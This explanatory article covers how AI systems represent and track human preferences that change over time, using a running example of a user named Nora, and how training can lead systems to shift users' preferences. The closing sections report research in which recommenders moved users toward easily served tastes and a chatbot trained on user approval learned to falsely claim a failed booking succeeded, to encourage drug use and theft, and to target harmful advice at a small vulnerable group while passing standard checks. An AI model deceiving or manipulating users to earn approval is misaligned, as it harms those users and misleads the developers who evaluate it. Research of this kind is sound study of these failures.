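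They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The model with fixed score levels did so in 13.4% of cases when it ranked answers by a score near the bottom of their predicted range (the lowest 1% of the distribution). Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions also fell, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

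Distributions are less useful for Nora. Her record gives the hike and the lake equal means, so the top of the fraction is zero and the prediction is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. Comparing only those two therefore can't reveal a spread, but comparisons with other outings might. If the hike beats both a dull outing and a good one half the time, and the good one always beats the dull one, only a wide spread for the hike fits the results. But the model still treats the scores for the hike and the lake as independent, so it can't represent the fact that Nora likes the hike most when she likes the lake least. A cautious assistant using this model would avoid both and keep suggesting something she has never much liked or disliked.

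### One score for each context

If the date matters, an engineer can make it part of the input, so that the model scores the hike before the illness and the hike after it separately. This keeps the advantages of scores, and Nora's two rankings no longer cancel out. The results on Anthropic's data suggest that the gain can be large. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer in just 3.7% of the jailbreak tests, far below the 13.4% that a cautious use of distributions achieved. (It was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer would need both models and a way to combine them.)

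To elicit such scores, the assistant has to record the context of each comparison. Someone has to know which contexts matter, and each context has fewer comparisons. If Nora's choice depends on her health, the season, the weather and her company, with two possibilities each, there are 16 combinations, and 200 comparisons would provide only about 12 for each. A neural network can apply what it learns in one context to similar ones, but it may wrongly predict that Nora's preferences after she recovers from her illness are the same as before it.

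When nobody has recorded the context, a mixture may help. It stores several rankings and the probability that each one applies, such as a 50% chance that Nora ranks the hike first and a 50% chance that she ranks the lake first. Unlike separate distributions for each option, a mixture keeps the two options' scores linked. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists context-dependent mixtures among the proposed remedies for reward models whose users disagree. The assistant would still need to know which of Nora's answers belong together, because anonymous answers received one at a time would show only the overall 50:50 split.

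Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention conditional preference networks, which store statements such as "on a day alone, I prefer the lake to the hike" without numbers. People can make such statements directly. The network leaves two options unranked if no combination of its statements ranks them.

### Several scores, and pairs without a ranking

A system can keep values separate by giving each option a list of numbers, called a vector, with one number for each value. The hike might get 5 for adventure and 2 for rest, and the lake 2 for adventure and 5 for rest. One option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This produces a partial ranking, in which the hike and the lake are incomparable. Intervals can also produce a partial ranking. If the hike's score lies between 3 and 8 and the lake's between 4 and 7, neither ranks above the other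 because the intervals overlap.

Drago and colleagues show how to learn vectors from comparisons. The screen offers four answers: the first option, the second, equally good, and incomparable. With two values, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's advantage on each. The model gives each answer a strength:

- first option: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- second option: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- equally good: a
- incomparable: b + g × |d₁ − d₂| / √2

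The constants a and b describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and g describes how sensitive she is to conflict. An answer's probability is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four strengths. For the hike and the lake, d₁ is 3 and d₂ is −3. With a = 0.5, b = 0 and g = 1/√2, the strengths are 0, 0, 0.5 and 3, so the probability of "incomparable" is 85%. If the hike were 3 points better on both values, the probability of "first option" would be 88%. The formula can therefore separate conflict from indifference, which a single "neither" button can't do.

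Vectors are harder to learn than scores. Drago and colleagues prove that, with more than one value, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a bowl-shaped penalty curve, in which every downhill step leads towards the best fit. For example, advantages of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both explain an "incomparable" answer well, but their midpoint, (0, 0), explains it badly. Training can therefore settle on a poor solution. The engineer must also choose the number of values in advance, because finding the smallest number that fits a given partial ranking is computationally intractable in general.

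A partial ranking would also misrepresent Nora. The hike has always offered more adventure and the lake more rest, so the vectors for the two options may not have changed. She gave adventure more weight before her illness and gives rest more weight now. Without those weights, the options are incomparable under this encoding in both periods, although she had a firm preference each time. With weights that depend on the date, the encoding again reduces to a single score for each context.

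A language model that has to act on a partial ranking may also fill in the gaps itself. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models sets of preferences and asked about pairs that those preferences left unranked. Some models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", and rewriting the preferences in everyday language didn't help.

### Rules about what happens over time

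Most reward functions score a plan by adding up a separate reward for each step. Suppose Nora wants to keep her promises. Whether going hiking on Saturday keeps a promise depends on what she said to her brother in March, so the reward function can't represent this wish unless an engineer has included the promise in the description of Saturday's situation.

A utility function over whole histories could express it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such functions can be extremely hard to learn or maximise. They recommend more structured forms. Temporal logics extend ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually", so a system can store the rule "if Nora promises a hike, she eventually goes on it". Reward machines track what has happened and change the rewards when certain events occur. A machine for Nora could have two states. In the first, the hike earns 1 point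 and the lake 0. Her illness moves the machine to the second state, where these rewards are swapped.

People could state such rules themselves, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work on learning them from behaviour. With such a rule, Nora's machine would describe both of her preferences correctly and distinguish them by an event instead of a date. But someone has to know which event changed her mind. If it was a conversation with another patient, the rule would be wrong for her next illness. In Li and colleagues' survey, large shifts followed fewer than one in five events, so a machine that switched Nora's rewards after every major event would often be wrong.

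### Values with reasons

An assistant could store what Nora looks for in outings instead of how she ranks them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) do this with "values cards". Each card lists what a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend, for example, the card would include whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open.

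In their trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and explained what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. Of the participants, 97% produced a card.

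To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else. If most agreed, the team drew an arrow between the two cards for that context. The network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages that gives more weight to arrows from cards that rank highly.

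When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. They also rated the process higher on questions of legitimacy than one in which people vote on written principles. Values seemed to carry over to new situations, since participants were about as likely to endorse a card from a different request (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). As the team added more participants' judgements, "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion stated most often, rose to the top of the ranking, whereas it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

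These results show that people accept the process, but not that the graph is accurate or improves a chatbot's behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. They had also instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive, a risk the team acknowledges. Like the explanations in Wu's choice blindness experiment, a person's fluent account of their values may also not match what drives their choices.

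A card could be useful for Nora. Suppose she has always wanted unhurried time with her brother. Before her illness they found it on mountain trails, and now they find it by the lake. The value is the same, so the assistant could suggest a canoe trip, which neither ranking mentions. Suppose instead that she used to value testing her limits and now values being present with people she loves. The graph could represent this change as an arrow only if people judge that she has become wiser. It has no arrow for a change that is neither a gain nor a loss.

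*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places the moral graph in a broader family called thick models of value. The researchers argue that preference data mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Writing values as plain text doesn't solve the problem, because a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't tell a chatbot whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Thick models therefore restrict what can count as a value. They may exclude anything that is merely a means to an end, require a link to what people do in real situations, test whether a value still seems good from several points of view, or accept a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one.

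Someone has to decide what each restriction excludes. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes and fads, but an assistant that plans Saturdays has to account for tastes too, and Nora may simply have come to like lakes. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

### Nora's illness in each encoding

| Encoding | What it stores | What it suggests for next Saturday | Where it fails |
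|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | A tie between hike and lake | Either | It ignores the date |
| Distribution of scores | A wide spread for both, if other comparisons reveal it | Something else, if the system is cautious | It can't tell which preference applies now |
| Score for each context | Hike ahead before the illness, lake ahead after it | The lake | Someone has to record the right context |
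| Vector or partial ranking | More adventure on the hike, more rest at the lake | Nothing definite without weights | It leaves out a firm preference |
| Temporal rule | Hike until the illness, lake afterwards | The lake | Someone has to know which event mattered |
| Value with reasons | What she wants from a Saturday, such as time with her brother | The lake, or a new outing that serves the same reason | Her account may be wrong, and the value may not settle the choice |

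The table assumes that the assistant has all 200 answers. It doesn't show how quickly each encoding would reflect the change as her answers came in, which depends on how the system updates the encoding.

### The case for a single score

When the assistant has to suggest something on Saturday morning, a single score per option lets it pick the highest, and gives reinforcement learning a clear target. With vectors, there is usually no single best option, only a set of options that nothing else beats on every value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that scores are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance about options that aren't on it.

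Scores also make better use of limited data when they fit the true preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares them with a general preference model, which estimates a probability for each pair of responses separately and can therefore represent cycles. In a simple example where the true preferences come from scores, the upper limit on the general model's error is larger by a factor of about √K, where K is the number of possible responses, or about ten for 100 responses. The general model learns about each pair only from comparisons of that pair, whereas a response's score draws on its comparisons with all 99 others. Errors of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the general model would need roughly 100 times as many comparisons to close the gap.

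Hidden context doesn't always distort scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned scores rank the options by their average value to people. A labeller's passing moods might come close to meeting this condition. Nora's illness doesn't, because it raised the lake's value to her and lowered the hike's.

Richer encodings may also only move the trade-off elsewhere. An engineer who uses distributions has to decide how cautious the system should be, and using the lowest 1% of a distribution is as much a choice as using its average. Vectors need weights, or a rule for incomparable pairs. The moral graph depends heavily on PageRank and on GPT-4's stories. Klingefjord and colleagues left out conflicts between values that the process couldn't resolve, which arose about 4% of the time, so a chatbot would have to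 use its own discretion in those cases.

This argument is strongest when the system must act at once and can't ask. If it can ask, it can use an encoding that marks pairs as unranked to decide when to do so. A single score also contains trade-offs that nobody chose. In Nora's case, the hike scored higher than the lake only because the assistant had included a museum in its questions.

### Which encoding predicts choices better?

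Few studies have compared encodings directly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested short descriptions of people's values that a language model wrote from examples of their ratings. The profiles held more usable information about the raters than demographic details did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples. Some information may be lost, but people can read and correct the profiles. The study leaves open how well a profile works when its values conflict.

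Language models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which researchers had usually treated as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. This supports using mixtures to describe inconsistent choices, but people's inconsistencies may have different causes from those of language models.

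None of this work followed people through a change like Nora's. As a first attempt, a researcher could use the kidney data that Keswani and colleagues released to fit one set of weights per person, a mixture, and separate weights for each session, then test which best predicts held-out answers. With only 60 answers per session, though, the separate weights might predict worse simply for lack of data.

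## How can a model follow a preference over time?

Nora's assistant received her 200 answers one at a time. After each one, it had to determine how much weight to give her earlier answers. Four methods set this weight in different ways, and each suits a different pattern of change.

| Method | Pattern it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Give old answers less weight | Steady drift | Nora likes quiet days a little more each month |
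| Track a hidden preference | Drift whose speed is roughly known | The same, but the assistant also needs to know how sure it is |
| Detect a break | A sudden change that lasts | An illness reverses Nora's ranking |
| Switch between states | A few preferences that keep returning | Ruth wants a burger when hungry and a salad when sated |

### Giving old answers less weight

The simplest method multiplies an answer's weight by a fixed discount, γ, at each time step. With a discount of 0.9, an answer ten steps old counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a new one. If Nora gives one answer per step and all her answers count equally, she has to choose the lake 100 times after her illness for it to draw level with the hike, but with the discount, the lake takes the lead the seventh time she chooses it.

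Discounting older choices makes the estimate less accurate when the preference doesn't change. If a labeller consistently has a 75% chance of picking the warm answer, an average of 200 equally weighted choices is typically off by about 3 percentage points. With a discount of 0.9, the typical error is 10 points however long the record is, because the weighted average is only as precise as an ordinary average of 19 choices.

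Son, Bankes and colleagues brought discounting to language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2025). They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model itself on people's comparisons. In DPO an answer's score is

score = τ × log(new probability / old probability)

where the probabilities are the model's chances of writing that answer now and before this training began, and τ is a constant. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into P, the predicted probability of the person's pick. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) adds only the discount:

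loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P)

t is the step at which the person made the comparison and T is the present, so comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. Suppose training has made the warm answer twice as likely as before and the blunt answer half as likely. If τ is 1, the scores differ by 1.39 and P is 0.8. The penalty is 0.22 for a comparison from the latest step and 0.08 for one made ten steps earlier.

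The method needs a date for every comparison. Son and colleagues also prove a limit on its error. The limit holds for both sudden and gradual changes in preferences, provided that there are some comparisons at every step, the starting model already produces a wide enough range of answers, and the total change in preferences has a known upper bound, B. The proof covers a simplified kind of model with d adjustable numbers and sets the discount at 1 − √(B / (d × T)), so older comparisons lose weight faster when B is larger. Halving the error limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for methods that assume fixed preferences.

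### How well NS-DPO worked

A synthetic test used 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The simulated preference stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted the final preference much better than ordinary DPO did. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent comparisons, did about as well as NS-DPO, but it took longer to train and was more sensitive to the size of the window. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the formula's value of about 0.94. A developer who misjudges the amount of drift may therefore lose little accuracy, at least when the preference has been steady for the last third of the record.

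Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift. In one, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final opinions, compared with about 55% for methods without a discount. In the other two, one automatic judge labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the judge changed late and the change reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. It matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift.

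Adding the date to the prompt barely helped, even though it would let a model learn a separate preference for each period. Encodings that score each context separately could have the same problem, because a model may not use the right context even when it is given.

The drift in these tests came from splicing together data from different countries or judges, so nobody actually changed their mind. In one set of tests, the team also calculated the discount from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. A switch at step 81 would give a discount of 0.76, and one at step 51 would give 0.91. NS-DPO also produces a finished model that stops learning once people start to use it.

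Discounting older answers could reduce accuracy for people whose answers are noisy but whose preferences barely change. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, a discount factor of 0.9 per question would have left the equivalent of 19 answers to estimate the weights of eight features. That would probably have reduced accuracy more than the small drift did.

### Forgetting selectively

A single discount makes everything fade at the same speed. Later methods try to forget only what has become outdated.

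Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, applies discounting within a conversation. A message's weight falls with its age, and it falls faster when the user's new message closely resembles an earlier one, because the new message may reverse the earlier one, as "I don't love X" reverses "I love X". For example, if the decay constant is normally 8 turns, a message ten turns old has a weight of e^(−10/8), or 0.29. If a close match cuts the constant to 4, the weight drops to 0.08. The developer's instructions, including safety rules, don't fade.

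Liao reports that the method resolves conflicts between old and new statements better than earlier methods, as judged by a language model. But his motivating example is a user who says "I love spicy food" and, ten turns later, "I have a stomach ache". These sentences share almost no words, so the similarity rule may not detect the conflict. The training pairs also treat the answer that fits the current state as right and one that fits an earlier state as wrong, so they don't train the model to recognise when an old preference still holds.

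*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) deals with people whose preferences change in only some respects. A user who switches from wanting concise answers to detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. The system chooses among answers from several chatbots and sees the user's rating only for the one it chose, which researchers call a bandit problem. It stores how uncertain it is about each combination of features, and every rating reduces the uncertainty about the features involved. If its prediction was further off than usual for that user, the system adds back some uncertainty for those features alone, in proportion to the square of the error. The uncertainty never exceeds its level before the system saw any data.

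The test used the PRISM ratings with simulated reversals of some users' preferences. At moderate drift, the method scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting. With stable preferences, it did about as well as choosing the highest prediction. A model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random (0.537). But the simulated reversals changed only part of what a user wanted, as the method assumes. If a change affected everything, forgetting selectively would have no advantage.

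Choosing the discount remains difficult. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) finds that the best value depends on the total drift, which the system would have to know in advance. A version that doesn't need to know the drift has a weaker guarantee. Adjusting the discount as answers arrive is hard because each round brings only one new answer.

Discounting can also leave a system with no evidence about options it has stopped offering. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that options with low rewards may receive few recent observations. If Nora's assistant now suggests only lakes, its evidence about hiking counts for less over time, and it won't detect that she wants to hike again. Occasional random suggestions help with this. In *PREFER* (2026), which summarises product reviews for individual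 readers, a simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system followed the change with a delay, but the one that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better.

### Tracking a preference that moves

Another approach treats the preference as a hidden number that changes a little between answers. The system stores its best estimate of that number and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Engineers call this method the Kalman filter and have long used it to track moving objects from noisy measurements.

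Suppose the assistant estimates how strongly Nora prefers the hike to the lake at 2, with a variance of 1. She then gives a rating that implies 0, and ratings like hers have a noise variance of 2. If her preference may also have drifted since the last answer, the assistant adds the drift variance to its own uncertainty before comparing the two:

share = (old variance + drift) / (old variance + drift + noise)

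new estimate = old estimate + share × (answer − old estimate)

With a drift variance of 1, the share is 2/4, so the assistant moves its estimate halfway towards her answer, to 1.0. If it assumes no drift, the share is 1/3, and the same answer moves the estimate only to 1.33.

One answer can't show which assumption is right, because drift and noise add up to 3 in each row below, so the assistant expects the same typical gap between its estimate and her next answer.

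| Assumed drift | Assumed noise | Share | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.5 |

The assistant needs to repeat questions, some close together and some far apart, to distinguish noise in a person's answers from drift in their preferences. If it treats noise as drift, it will change its estimate after every mistaken answer. The opposite error leaves it with an outdated estimate and too small a variance.

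Discounting makes the same assumption implicitly. When drift and noise stay constant, the share settles at a fixed value, and the filter becomes a discount of 1 minus that share. In the example with a drift of 1 and a noise of 2, the discount is 0.5. A discount of 0.9 assumes that the noise variance is 90 times the drift variance per step. Unlike discounting, the filter also stores a variance, which grows while Nora is silent. If five steps pass before her next answer, the accumulated drift variance reaches 5, and the same answer moves the estimate from 2 to 0.5.

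Systems that work from a window of recent answers also have to balance drift and noise. *BECON* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of a system that infers drifting preferences from its last L observations. One part of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, because a longer window averages out noise, and the other grows in proportion to L, because it also includes more outdated data. If drift becomes eight times as fast, the window that minimizes the limit is about a quarter as long.

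Both discounting and the filter respond slowly to a sudden change. An assistant that has settled on a share of 0.1 needs seven answers to cover half the distance to Nora's new preference, and during those weeks it estimates that she likes the hike and the lake about equally. Raising the share would speed this up, but it would also make the assistant overreact to her slips from then on.

### Detecting a break

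A system that looks for breaks gives all answers full weight until the recent ones fit a new preference much better than the old one, and then starts again. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy* describes this restart as a special case of discounting, with a discount factor of 0 at the break and 1 at all other times. The paper leaves open how to choose values between 0 and 1 as evidence arrives.

Suppose the assistant expects Nora to pick her preferred outing 90% of the time and gives a 1% chance that her preference reversed just before her latest answers. She then picks the lake, which is nine times as likely if her preference has reversed. Because reversals are rare, the chance that one has happened is still 8%. It rises to 45% after a second lake choice in a row and 88% after a third. An assistant that gave reversals a prior chance of 0.1% would need about one more lake choice to reach about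 the same probability.

This works only if her answers are fairly consistent. If she picked her preferred outing only 60% of the time, she would have to choose the lake 12 times in a row before a reversal became more likely than not. Slow drift is also hard to detect, because no single answer is surprising enough to reveal it. By the time the system restarts, much of its record may be outdated, and it discards the useful part along with the rest.

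PEARL responds much sooner than a detector of this kind. It tracks each user's average error and gives the latest error a weight of 0.7. If the average is 0.1 and one prediction is off by 0.5, the average jumps to 0.38, and the system starts to try other answers. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe this as detecting a shift within a single interaction, but a careless rating has the same effect. The system adds uncertainty after about 40% of all interactions, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a change. False alarms do little harm if they only lead to a slightly worse choice of answer, but they would do much more if each alarm erased what the system had learned about a person.

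### States that come back

Some preferences alternate with a person's state. Suppose Ruth picks a burger 90% of the time when she is hungry and a salad 90% of the time when she is full. A system can store both preferences along with the probability that she is in each state. If it starts with a 50% chance that she is hungry and sees her pick a burger, that chance rises to 90%. If her state stays the same until the next order 80% of the time, the chance that she will be hungry then is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the system predicts another burger with 69% probability.

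The other methods do badly when preferences alternate. If Ruth orders twice a day, always hungry at noon and full at four, a system that uses only her latest order would be right 18% of the time, and one that weights all her orders equally would be right half the time. A break detector might restart repeatedly, each time discarding a preference that was about to return. A system that has the time of day, or the time she last ate, doesn't have to infer whether she is hungry and can be right 90% of the time.

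Some indirect evidence of this problem comes from real data. *MEMOIR* (2026), a recommendation method tested on Amazon reviews, assumes that tastes keep moving in a consistent direction. Its rankings improved most for users whose tastes changed a lot or hardly at all. This may be because following a trend doesn't improve, and may worsen, rankings for users in between whose tastes go back and forth, but the tests didn't check this.

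Storing recurring states has its own risk. If Nora's assistant stored one preference for her energetic weeks and another for her tired ones, it would treat her answers after the illness as a long run of tiredness. It would correctly suggest the lake but keep predicting that she would want the mountains again. It also couldn't represent a preference that fits neither state.

### Updating a written profile

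Many assistants keep notes on a user, such as "Nora likes mountain hikes", and read them before answering. Short notes have an advantage over a full record of past conversations. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Natural Personalization* that language models followed simulated users' preferences much less well as the history grew. But a note has no variance or discount, so the assistant needs another way to decide what to do when something contradicts the note.

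Overwriting a noted preference makes sense when the person says it has changed, or when she repeatedly chooses differently in the same circumstances. Even then, the assistant should keep the old note with an end date, so that it can recognize the old preference if it returns. If the circumstances explain the new choice, the old note should remain current. The user with the stomach ache needs mild food today, but that is no reason to think he will dislike curry next month.

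If the evidence is ambiguous, the assistant can ask. Suppose a question annoys Nora by 1 unit and a wasted Saturday annoys her by 10. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the assistant's best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With the figures from the break example, the assistant should suggest the hike after one lake, since the chance of a reversal is 8%. It should ask after two or three lakes, since even after three there is a 12% chance that she prefers the hike. After four, that chance is below 2%, and the assistant can change the note without asking.

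Current models have trouble using a stored preference even when it is still correct. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same user request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. He has plenty of credit on his wristband in one situation and just enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations when it had four to choose from, but when it had to write its own, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and buy coffee somewhere else later.

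Across the eight models, written replies suited both situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs and applied the preference both times in 71% to 92%. A language model graded these replies. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which a reply offered one option for each case without committing to either, although such a reply can be sensible when the assistant is unsure. When Claude Opus 5 chose among ready-made replies, an instruction to distinguish whether a preference is true from whether it applies reduced its misuse from 11.5% to 3.6%. Such instructions had less effect on the replies models wrote themselves. Notes that include the circumstances, such as "hand-poured coffee when he can afford it", might help more, but someone has to learn the circumstances first.

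### When the person is still finding out

Asking Nora assumes she knows the answer. She may never have been in a canoe, or may have hiked only once, in the rain. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot can help someone who is still learning what she likes. In each round, the person asks for one of several options. The robot gives her that option or a different one, and she finds out how good it is. The robot sees only her requests, not how much she enjoys the results.

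If she already knows her tastes and only slips now and then, the robot can give her whatever she has asked for most often. If she is still learning them, the same rule can fail permanently. After one wet hike, she asks for the lake. The robot then chooses the lake every time, so she never has a dry hike and never asks for one, and her requests look like a firm preference even though they reflect one bad day.

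Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option either succeeded or failed whenever the person got it. One simulated person asked for the option that had worked best so far 90% of the time and for a random one otherwise. A robot that knew this gained her 2.13 extra successes on average, while a robot that assumed she already knew her tastes reduced her successes by 3.95. This assumption was worse than giving no help for four of the five ways of learning they tested.

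A person who learns badly alone can be easy for a robot to help. One simulated person repeated an option if it had just succeeded and switched at random if it had failed. She never settled on the best option by herself, but the robot could infer from each request whether the last round had succeeded. With the robot's help, she averaged 3.5 fewer successes than if she had always had the best option. The best unaided learner averaged 3.2 fewer.

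When the robot could choose between acting and letting the person act, it learned to try out the options for her first, then watch what she asked for, and finally keep giving her the option that seemed best. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people who avoid risk and to robots that can see the rewards.

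Training the robot requires an assumption about how the person learns, and a wrong assumption can do harm. When a robot trained for a person who switches after failures was paired with a person who usually repeats her best option, she had 0.60 fewer successes. Training for the person who usually repeats her best option was safer, because that robot helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. Nobody has shown that real people learn in any of these ways, which Chan and colleagues name as a major limitation.

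Their model also keeps the person's tastes fixed while she discovers them. If Nora fell ill after the robot had settled on hiking, it would keep taking her up mountains because it would have stopped watching what she asks for. Each outing in the model only shows her how much she already likes something. But a summer of canoe trips might also make her fond of canoeing, and then the robot's choice of what to try would affect what she ends up wanting.

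## Do AI systems change the preferences they learn?

An AI system can change people's preferences by asking about them or through ordinary use, and its training can reward it for changing them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe elicitation as "an intervention in preference formation". In the research they review, choosing changes preferences most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. The effect is smaller than psychologists once thought, because part of what they measured was an artefact of their experiments. If Nora has no view on canoeing and her assistant makes her choose between a canoe trip and a picnic, she may come away with a preference she didn't have before.

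Using an AI system can change people's preferences even if the system never asks about them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people's behaviour shapes their preferences as well as reflecting them. People also tend to prefer activities they find easy. If an app suggests canoe trips because Nora once clicked on one, she may go more often, get better at paddling and enjoy it more. She then clicks on more trips, and the app suggests more of them. This can happen even if the app follows a fixed rule and nobody has trained it to influence her.

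Training can add an influence incentive, which is a feature of the training objective that makes changing people's preferences part of the best strategy.

### How training can reward a changed preference

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get as many thumbs-up as possible. One user, Omar, prefers blunt advice. He approves of 40% of the chatbot's warm answers and, because good blunt advice is hard to write, only 60% of its blunt ones. But three conversations full of warm answers would lead him to like warmth. Warm answers are easy to write, so he would then approve of 90% of them.

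If he rates one answer in each of ten conversations, a chatbot that stays blunt can expect 6 thumbs-up. A chatbot that is warm from the start can expect more:

3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5

Training tries out different ways of answering and strengthens those that earn more approval over the ten conversations, so it will favour warmth. Nobody at the company intended to change what Omar wants. The chatbot doesn't need to plan the change either, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether it comes from his old preference or his new one.

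The incentive to change Omar's preferences depends on how many conversations the training counts. Over four conversations, bluntness gets 2.4 thumbs-up and warmth 2.1, so training would favour bluntness. The two strategies tie over five conversations, and warmth gets more over six or more. A myopic system, which learns only from the reaction to its current answer, has no such incentive, but it could still change Omar's preferences by accident, as the canoe app might change Nora's.

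### Recommenders that move their users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this mechanism with simulated users. A recommender system chooses the items in a feed, such as videos or posts. Each user's preference and each item had a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items whose direction was closer to their preference. Users were programmed to gradually adopt preferences that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. The team adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes.

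Some preferences were also easier to serve because users who held them chose more consistently. β, which measures how reliably someone picks the better option, peaked at 4 in one part of the circle and at 1 in another. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by moving users towards preferences with a high β.

One recommender learned to maximise engagement with the next item, and another to maximise total engagement over time. Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the feed had been random.

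| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but by their original preferences, users gained nothing from the items they chose. It had shifted most users' preferences towards one spot on the circle. The short-term recommender also did this, but less, so myopic training reduced the shift without preventing it.

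The penalty in the last row favors items that also suit users' original preferences and the preferences they would have had under a random feed. The recommender was trained on both measures, so its good scores on them are unsurprising. The more useful result is that the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28.

A company can't see its users' preferences, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated browsing histories and predict how they would change under a new recommender. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful long-term recommender, giving it a total of 8.91 over the three measures when the true total was 6.33.

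The simulation shows that if people adapt to their feeds as the simulated users did, a system trained for long-term engagement can learn to exploit this without being told to. It can't show that real people adapt this way, because the researchers programmed the users to do so. They also chose a setting in which changing users would increase long-term engagement.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

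Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a chatbot, a small version of Llama 3 that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved answers more likely.

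The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, users tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users approved of encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily have missed this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

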